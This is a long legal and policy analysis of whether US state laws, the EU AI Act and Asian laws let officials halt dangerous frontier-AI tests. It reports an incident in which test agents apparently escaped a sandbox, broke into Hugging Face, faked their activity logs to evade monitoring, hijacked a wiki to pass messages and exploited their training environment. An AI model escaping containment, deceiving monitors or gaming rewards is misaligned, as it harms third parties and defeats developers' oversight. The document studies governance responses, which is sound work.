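| **Whom does it cover?** | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
| **What must they publish?** | A safety framework (large developers) and a transparency report with each new model | The same | The same, plus the results of a yearly independent audit; framework and audits start in 2028 |
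| **Which incidents must they report?** | Critical safety incidents | The same definition | The same definition |
| **How fast?** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after they have reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after they have reason to believe one occurred |
| **How fast if death or serious injury is imminent?** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Who receives the report?** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
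| **Who enforces the main duties?** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **May a court order a halt?** | No provision for it | No provision for it | No provision for it |

The framework is a document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The developer must publish and follow it, but largely decides what to commit to in it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks, without prescribing particular standards.

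New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies only the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. Although the rule resembles a permit requirement, neither law lets the regulator reject or suspend a statement because a test is dangerous. A developer that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

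### What the laws require for internal use

All three laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and they exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. A lab therefore does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, such as the prototype that caused most of the damage in July.

Two other duties do cover internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California it may choose a different schedule if that schedule is reasonable, but in New York it needs the regulator's agreement for a different one. In either state, a summary could easily arrive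 weeks after a short test ends.

The word "any" is also a weakness. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has a reason to assess less if its duty to report depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum. They also criticize limits on sharing what the states learn. California's emergency office must restrict the summaries to people who need to know, and SB 53 does not expressly let it forward them to the attorney general, who would have to bring any case. New York's regulator, by contrast, may send them to other agencies.

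### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report depends on a definition with four limbs, which is the same in all three states. An incident qualifies if it involves any of the following:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
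4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July events don't meet the first or third criterion because nobody was hurt. They come closer to meeting the second, because a catastrophic risk can come from a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. Stolen code counts toward those losses because the laws include intangible property, but no public estimate of the damage at Hugging Face comes near $1 billion.

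That leaves the fourth limb, which does not require any injury. It has three elements, and all of them have to be present.

**Deception.** In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that OpenAI's agents might simply have used every available means of solving their task, and that public reports did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigation published in August makes deception much easier to argue. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a fairly clear way to deceive whoever monitors the agents.

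**The evaluation exception.** SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. That is narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking such as taking over an internal service, but it did not design the test to find out whether agents would falsify their records. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exception.

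The exception is sensible because labs deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and a duty to report every deception would discourage such tests. But suppose a lab tests whether agents will trick their monitors and escape, and the agents reach another company's servers. The lab could claim the exception, even though this is the kind of escape officials most need to know about. The state would have to argue that the agents left the context of the evaluation when they left the sandbox, which is plausible but not obvious from the text.

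**Increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest element. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the potential for harm, and that a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of mass injury. But the word "demonstrates" points to what an incident reveals rather than how much damage it does. Hundreds of agents cooperated to get administrator-level access to another company's systems while evading their developer's monitoring. That is at least some evidence of what similar agents could do to a hospital or a power grid.

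So the July events were arguably reportable under the fourth limb, but OpenAI had a reasonable case for not reporting them. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before the detailed reports came out, but a spokesperson also told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They fit the fourth limb less well because those models mostly used access that people had left open.

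The analysis would be the same in New York and Illinois because their laws use the same definition, but New York's RAISE Act also requires that the model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, would meet that requirement if New Yorkers can use it. The unreleased prototype would meet it only if some of the work on it took place in New York.

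### Whether a report would have come in time

The difference between the deadlines matters if the takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which the company discovered after the July 4 outage, counts as a separate incident. The 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois would have required a report by about July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, had those laws been in force. California's 15-day deadline would have been about July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

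The 72-hour period in the other two states also starts earlier than California's reporting period. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, while theirs starts once the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by continuing to investigate.

Even a prompt report might have told officials very little. A developer has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and, in all three states, whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have powers to investigate and to write more detailed rules. New York's regulator can already require further information after an incident, but must adopt regulations first. Arnold and Llerena would also accept slower reports for many incidents, including ones like the July break-in,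 so companies can concentrate on fixing the problem. Slower reports are reasonable if their main purpose is to improve policy, but an official who may have to stop a test needs at least a brief notice immediately.

### When a developer breaks its own framework

In all three states, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This power may be more useful than the duty to report, because the attorney general doesn't have to show deception or catastrophic harm. For example, if OpenAI's framework included its new rule on pausing activities after an unresolved alert, ignoring that rule would be a violation.

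The attorney general might also get an injunction under an older law. In California, violating SB 53 would be an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. A lab would object that the legislature chose fines as the remedy, and that it knew how to authorize injunctions when it wanted them, since SB 53 provides for them in whistleblower cases. The attorney general has a good answer, because SB 53 also states that it does not limit remedies under existing law. New York's attorney general has a similar general power to seek injunctions against companies that repeatedly break the law. (California's November suit against OpenAI likewise rests on older law.)

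The judge would be enforcing the developer's own promises, so this is still not a power to halt testing. If the framework allows a test to continue after an alert, an order to follow the framework would allow it too. The developer can also change the framework, and has up to 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The law gives developers an incentive to keep their frameworks ambiguous, since precise promises are easier to enforce against them.

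### The ban that New York removed

New York's legislature originally went further. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported. The bill would also have let the attorney general seek an injunction.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass separately. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the changes replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. The amendment repealed the original article and substituted one that does not ban unsafe deployment and authorizes the attorney general only to recover fines. Hochul signed the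 amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original ban would probably not have stopped the July test, because it applied to deployment and OpenAI was testing its models internally. But it would have given a judge a safety standard to apply. The amended law dropped that standard in exchange for giving companies more consistent rules across the states. California had made a similar compromise when it passed SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047.

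### Federal efforts to override the state laws

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a lighter national standard. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both actions and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's objection that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel a state law. The objection is strong against the order, because the order can direct federal lawyers to sue but leaves the decision to judges. No court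 had ruled on the theory in the Colorado dispute before the state rewrote its law in May.

Congress could override the state laws, but as of early December it has not. A June House draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

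The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. All three state laws require transparency and incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits. In November Trahan called for letting states keep laws that protect people more than federal law does. Her position may matter more in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

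The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so attorneys general could still sue for unfair competition, which is their best way to get an injunction. Officials would lose a source of evidence about tests unless the federal reports replaced it.

### The two cases under state AI laws

In the escape case, the company that finds the agents can report them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public. The office can choose whether to review the report, but it cannot order the lab to do anything. The lab's own report would be due 15 days later in California. In New York or Illinois, it would be due on Monday evening, provided the incident met the definition. If agents had entered a hospital's systems and put patients in imminent danger, the lab might have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, but it could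 keep the test running.

The victim would also have trouble proving that the lab must report. The victim's logs are evidence of a break-in, but the fourth limb applies only if the agents deceived the lab, and the evidence for that is in the lab's records. The attorney general could already request a restraining order, and the state AI laws would therefore add little to that request. If the lab promised in its framework to shut down escaped agents, its refusal to do so would be one more unlawful act that the attorney general could put before the judge.

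The laws are more useful in the warning case. If the employee has seen agents deceive the lab's monitoring, the fourth limb may apply even though nobody has been harmed. Her report to her superiors could give the lab the facts that start the 72-hour period. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. A violation may be easier for her to report, because she would only need reasonable cause to believe that the lab was breaking its framework. New York's act has no such protection.

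Large developers in California and Illinois must also have an internal channel where employees can give these warnings anonymously. But they only have to update the employee monthly and inform directors quarterly, so a short test would end before the first update.

If a lab fires an employee for reporting a test to the attorney general, California's law lets her ask a judge for a temporary injunction. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab retaliated, and an appeal does not suspend the order. She could therefore get her job back while the test is still running.

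## The EU AI Act and suspension powers in Korea, Vietnam and China

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, goes further than the American state laws. Through its AI Office, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can demand information from a developer, examine its models and require it to take a model off the European market. The Act applies to any company that sells a model in Europe, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But the EU wrote it mainly as a product law, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers testing a model that is not for sale.

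The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, can do many kinds of task. A system is a finished application built on a model, such as ChatGPT. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

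### The exclusion for testing

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. According to the law firm Freshfields, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting into service can include a developer's own use, but the Act applies that term only to systems, not models. On a strict reading, the Commission could do nothing about the OpenAI prototype that caused most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never supplied it to anyone. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exclusion probably puts the break-in outside the Act's reporting rules.

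The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Trying out a hiring tool on real applicants would be an example. ExploitGym does not fit this definition, even if its agents reached the internet, because OpenAI meant it to be a simulation. A court might read the phrase more loosely to protect people outside the laboratory, but the definition makes this difficult.

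According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

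Scannell's argument fits the Act's wording better. The Act's definitions depend on supply, and a developer whose agent breaks into a European server has not supplied the agent to anyone, though the agent may well affect the market. The official's theory makes more sense as policy, because otherwise a developer would have fewer duties for an agent it had lost control of than for one it had sold. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

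### Internal use and new versions of a released model

Labs also use unreleased models for everyday work such as writing code, which may not count as testing. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Neither the recital nor the guidelines are binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make any final ruling.

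A model that writes much of the code for a lab's commercial products might meet this test. ExploitGym is a harder case because its results help OpenAI design product safeguards, but do not clearly make the prototype essential to the products. The condition about people's rights may be easier to meet if escaped agents take personal data. Euronews reported that the July incident affected customers in the EU, but that alone does not show that anyone's rights were affected.

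*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety group Apollo Research, sets out four ways in which the Act might cover internal deployment, along with the objections. It reads article 2(8) as excluding only activities that come before any deployment, internal or external, so a lab would lose the exclusion once it gave a model to its own staff to work with. This reading would not bring ExploitGym under the Act, because ExploitGym was an experiment, and Apollo Research accepts that the position of general-purpose models is uncertain. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) nevertheless warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Whether the Act covers internal deployment will matter more as labs use unreleased models to develop the next ones.

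The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He is right, and the uncertainty would be worst in an emergency, when a lab's lawyers would have to decide quickly whether the Commission can give the lab orders.

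A lab has less room to object if it is testing a new version of a model already on sale in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts is part of that model's lifecycle. If a lab trained a released model further and tested the result, the Commission could treat it as a later version of the released model, and the exclusion would no longer apply. A successor with its own main training run would be a new model, so the lab could claim the exclusion until release. The distinction is fairly easy to apply but has little to do with danger, because further training can make an old model much better at hacking.

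*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission takes a broader view, in which the duty to assess and reduce risks runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Parts of the Act support this. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen long before release. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. At least part of July's danger came from development, since OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

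However, a lab could argue that the duties in article 55 begin only on release, when the developer has to account for what it did earlier. Recital 97 supports this reading, because it applies the duties "once" a model is on the market.

The Commission would not have to win every part of this dispute in the case of the July incident. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, as the trade association European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out. Press reports cited by Perez put its general release at about July 9, two days before the break-in began. But a lab in OpenAI's position could take the released model out of the test and continue with the prototype.

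### What the Commission can require

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the break-in. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and may use its formal powers when those are not enough.

Under article 91, the Commission can demand any information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. Under article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if that information is insufficient. It must first consult a board of representatives from the EU's member states. It can then require access to the model, including its source code, and bring in outside experts.

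A developer that watched such an evaluation could adapt the model's behavior to pass it. In comments on the Commission's draft rules for evaluations, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a provision that would let the Commission require developers to turn off logging that could track the Commission's tests.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest power, although the Commission lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the Office's powers. The disagreement may come partly from the word "request". The Commission cannot disconnect a model itself, but it can fine a developer that refuses a request, so the developer has a legal duty to comply.

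Under article 101, the fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that labs based in the United States are still within the EU's reach, and that blocking an evaluation is enough to incur a fine.

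Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the supply of a model to others, so a lab could obey and keep running its own copy. A request to reduce a risk could also cover the lab's own use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict internet access until a lab had fixed its safety problems. This would have suited the July test, because it would have addressed the danger and let OpenAI continue the exercises on a sealed network. However, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

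The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts but must obey in the meantime unless a judge suspends the measure. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency on preliminary evidence of a violation, but the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not.

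The Act has no fixed test for when a developer may resume. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This is better than letting each lab set its own conditions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer.

### The Code of Practice

A Code of Practice published in 2025 details how developers should manage systemic risks, which Article 55 covers only briefly. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk in particular, including loss of control and cyberattacks. They promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

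The word "developing" matters because it could require a lab to pause work on an unreleased model. But the lab sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, as it does in the safety frameworks that the American state laws require. The Commission also can't fine a signatory simply for breaking the Code. A signatory relies on the Code to show that it complies with article 55, so if it breaks a promise, it has to prove that it complied in some other way.

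Signatories also promise to protect a model's weights from theft, including by the model itself. Once they learn that their model was involved in a serious incident, they have two days to send the AI Office a first report if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI found the stolen Hugging Face credentials on July 20, so if the break-in was a reportable cybersecurity breach, the report was due by July 25, twelve days after the intrusion ended.

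Some escapes have no obvious reporting deadline. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 and later filed a report. The Commission would not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the Act's standard of reporting serious incidents "without undue delay".

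OpenAI never reported another incident, in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report. Such reports would be more useful to the AI Office as warnings than as grounds for a fine, since the escapes in May came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission has tried to encourage reporting by clarifying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

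### What the AI Office did after July

On July 31, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies, six weeks after the break-in ended.

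Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews reported that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round.

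On October 9 the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss models escaping their developers' control. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate it. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, a fine or a restriction over the July incident.

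This is slow for an emergency, but not for a regulator that has just received new powers. The Next Web reported that the unit using these powers had 36 staff when they took effect. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. Political backing may be the hardest to get, because President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law.

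### National powers over high-risk systems

National authorities in the EU have separate powers over AI systems, two of which expressly let an official stop a test. Most of the rules concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure.

| Article | When may a national authority act? | What may it require? | Could it reach a test like ExploitGym? |
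|---|---|---|---|
| **79** | A system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and violates the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall, within 15 working days at most; if the company fails to act, a provisional ban or restriction | Unlikely, because the remedies concern supply and use |
| **80** | A company has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk | Compliance with the high-risk rules | No |
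| **82** | A high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous | Measures to remove the danger, by a deadline the authority sets | Unlikely, for the same reason as article 79 |
| **83** | Required markings, registration or documents are missing | Correction, then restriction or withdrawal | No |
| **76** | A real-world test has caused a serious incident or does not meet the Act's conditions | Changes to the test, or its suspension or termination | Only if an escape counts as real-world testing |
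| **57(11)** | A test in a supervised program poses significant risks that nobody can effectively reduce | Temporary or permanent suspension | Only if the lab has joined the program |

(Article 81 adds a procedure for the Commission to review national measures under article 79 when another country or the Commission itself objects.)

Article 76 is close to the power needed in this kind of emergency. A company that wants to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions must normally submit a plan and wait up to 30 days for approval. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the authority can stop the test after a serious incident without waiting for a court. But the rules suit planned tests on the public, such as trials of a recruitment or policing tool. A lab that accidentally lost control of its agents would not have submitted a plan covering that.

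Article 57(11) covers what the Act calls regulatory sandboxes, programs in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision. (The term does not refer to the isolated computing environments used to contain agents.) The authority has the logs and can halt the test, which is what an official would want in the warning case. But joining is voluntary, so a lab that expected trouble could stay out.

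A regulation amending the AI Act came into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The national powers in articles 76 and 79 to 83 also appear to have started in August as planned, but officials have few violations to act on until the requirements for high-risk systems apply.

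The postponed requirements include article 14, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The article gives this ability to whoever is using the system, but doesn't let an official order them to stop it.

### The two cases for an American lab selling in Europe

Suppose that in the escape case, the lab is in San Francisco and its agents are in a Paris company's servers. On Friday evening the company calls the AI Office. The Office could contact the lab at once and formally demand information by a short deadline, but it could hardly consult the member states and complete an evaluation by Monday. Without an evaluation, it cannot require the lab to reduce the systemic risk. It could require the lab to withdraw the model without an evaluation, but the model is an internal prototype, so the lab has nothing to withdraw.

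The Commission would still have leverage, because the lab sells other models in Europe. It could warn that a lab unable to contain its agents might have trouble showing that its commercial models are safe. But it would need evidence about those models themselves to restrict them. The company in Paris could also go to a French judge under French hacking law, since article 2(8) does not excuse developers from other laws. Enforcing the judge's order against computers in California would require the lab's cooperation or an American court, so the company would probably do better to sue in California first.

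The Act is more useful in the warning case. The employee could report the test through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and the Office can investigate a systemic risk even if nobody has been harmed. It could demand the logs and then access to the model, whereas the American officials she might turn to could at most subpoena records or inspect the premises. Since August, EU law has protected people who report violations of the Act, but an employee in San Francisco would probably have to rely on California's protections.

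She would help her case by explaining where the model came from. If the model is a further-trained version of one already on sale in Europe, the lab would have a weak basis for refusing. If it is new, the lab could answer that article 2(8) excludes the whole test, and the EU's courts might take years to decide whether a fine for refusing was lawful. Either way, the AI Office would need weeks to obtain access, complete an evaluation and require a measure, and a test like July's would be over by then.

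### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, as Perez notes. Under article 60, the head of a central government agency can request a shutdown when it is necessary to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The request can go to anyone who develops or uses the technology, as well as to companies that provide services with it, so the article could plausibly cover an internal test. The recipient is expected to comply unless it has a justifiable reason not to, but article 60 sets no penalty for refusing.

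The Korean power would therefore work if agents had disabled equipment in a Seoul hospital, provided the lab obeyed. It would not cover the theft of code from a software company, and it would rarely apply to agents still inside the lab, because they would rarely pose an urgent danger to anyone's life.

Korea's newer AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life if training it took at least 10^26 computing operations. The science minister can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The law also covers conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users, so an American lab with Korean customers could receive such an order. The order would have to concern a breach of the lab's duties, such as having no proper system for handling safety incidents. A company that ignored it would risk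 a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. Under article 12, when an AI system causes a serious incident, its developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or withdraw it and inform the authorities. The authorities can also require the system's suspension, withdrawal or reassessment when necessary. These powers would fit the escape case if the lab were operating in Vietnam. But the law applies to foreign companies only if they take part in AI activities there, and a lab probably does not do so just because its escaped agents reach a Vietnamese server. In the warning case, officials would first have to show that agents probing their test environment amounted to a serious incident.

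In China, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese lab's internal test is therefore outside the Measures, and the exclusion has no exception for tests in real-world conditions.

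China's Cybersecurity Law also lets the central government approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major public security emergency. Unlike the American president's power to close wire networks, this power does not require a war or the threat of one. The limits could cut escaped agents off from their targets, but the test could continue on the lab's own computers. Chinese officials often summon a company's executives and tell them what to change. A lab in Beijing would probably stop a test after such a meeting, even if the Measures exclude that test.

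## Voluntary agreements, government contracts and company commitments

American officials also get AI companies to stop activities by asking them to. Officials need no statute to make a request, but whether a company complies depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. Since June 2026, the White House has based its AI policy largely on such requests.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under section 3, officials use classified tests to measure models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and can voluntarily choose those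 partners with officials.

Before the order, some officials had publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Because the list includes development, officials also cannot use section 3 to require permits for internal tests.

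However, the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to issue an export directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The voluntary review is poorly suited to a test like July's. The 30 days come before a planned release, so they would never begin for a prototype that a lab intends to keep internal. A developer can choose to ask whether a model still under development is covered, which might bring a dangerous prototype to officials' attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders could not easily judge the criteria or the length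 of the review because the government kept the framework confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9, urged Trump to publish it.

### The federal testing center

The government tests AI models mainly through a small center in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

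The center depends on agreements with the labs. Under the first agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic let it examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results. In May 2026 several more companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Such access lets the center tell a lab that a model is dangerous, but not stop the lab from running it. A tester with a copy of a model may also know nothing about the lab's experiments with it.

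The center's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office. In November the Associated Press reported that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' version of the same story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

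A center closer to the president might get a faster answer from a lab, since its staff could take a worrying result straight to people whom chief executives are reluctant to refuse. But the lab would also find it harder to tell a technical finding from a political demand. If the center published its evidence, outsiders could check it, and a skeptical lab would have less excuse to ignore a correct warning.

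### Whether the testing is really voluntary

In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of users because the government asked it to. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, took this as proof that the executive order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

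1. The government has shown that it can and will take a model away from the public, as it did with Anthropic's.
2. A lab earns back the cost of training a model mainly in the first few months of broad release, so even a short delay is very expensive.
3. A lab that receives a request to hold back a model therefore cannot afford to refuse.
4. A request that nobody can afford to refuse works like a licensing requirement.

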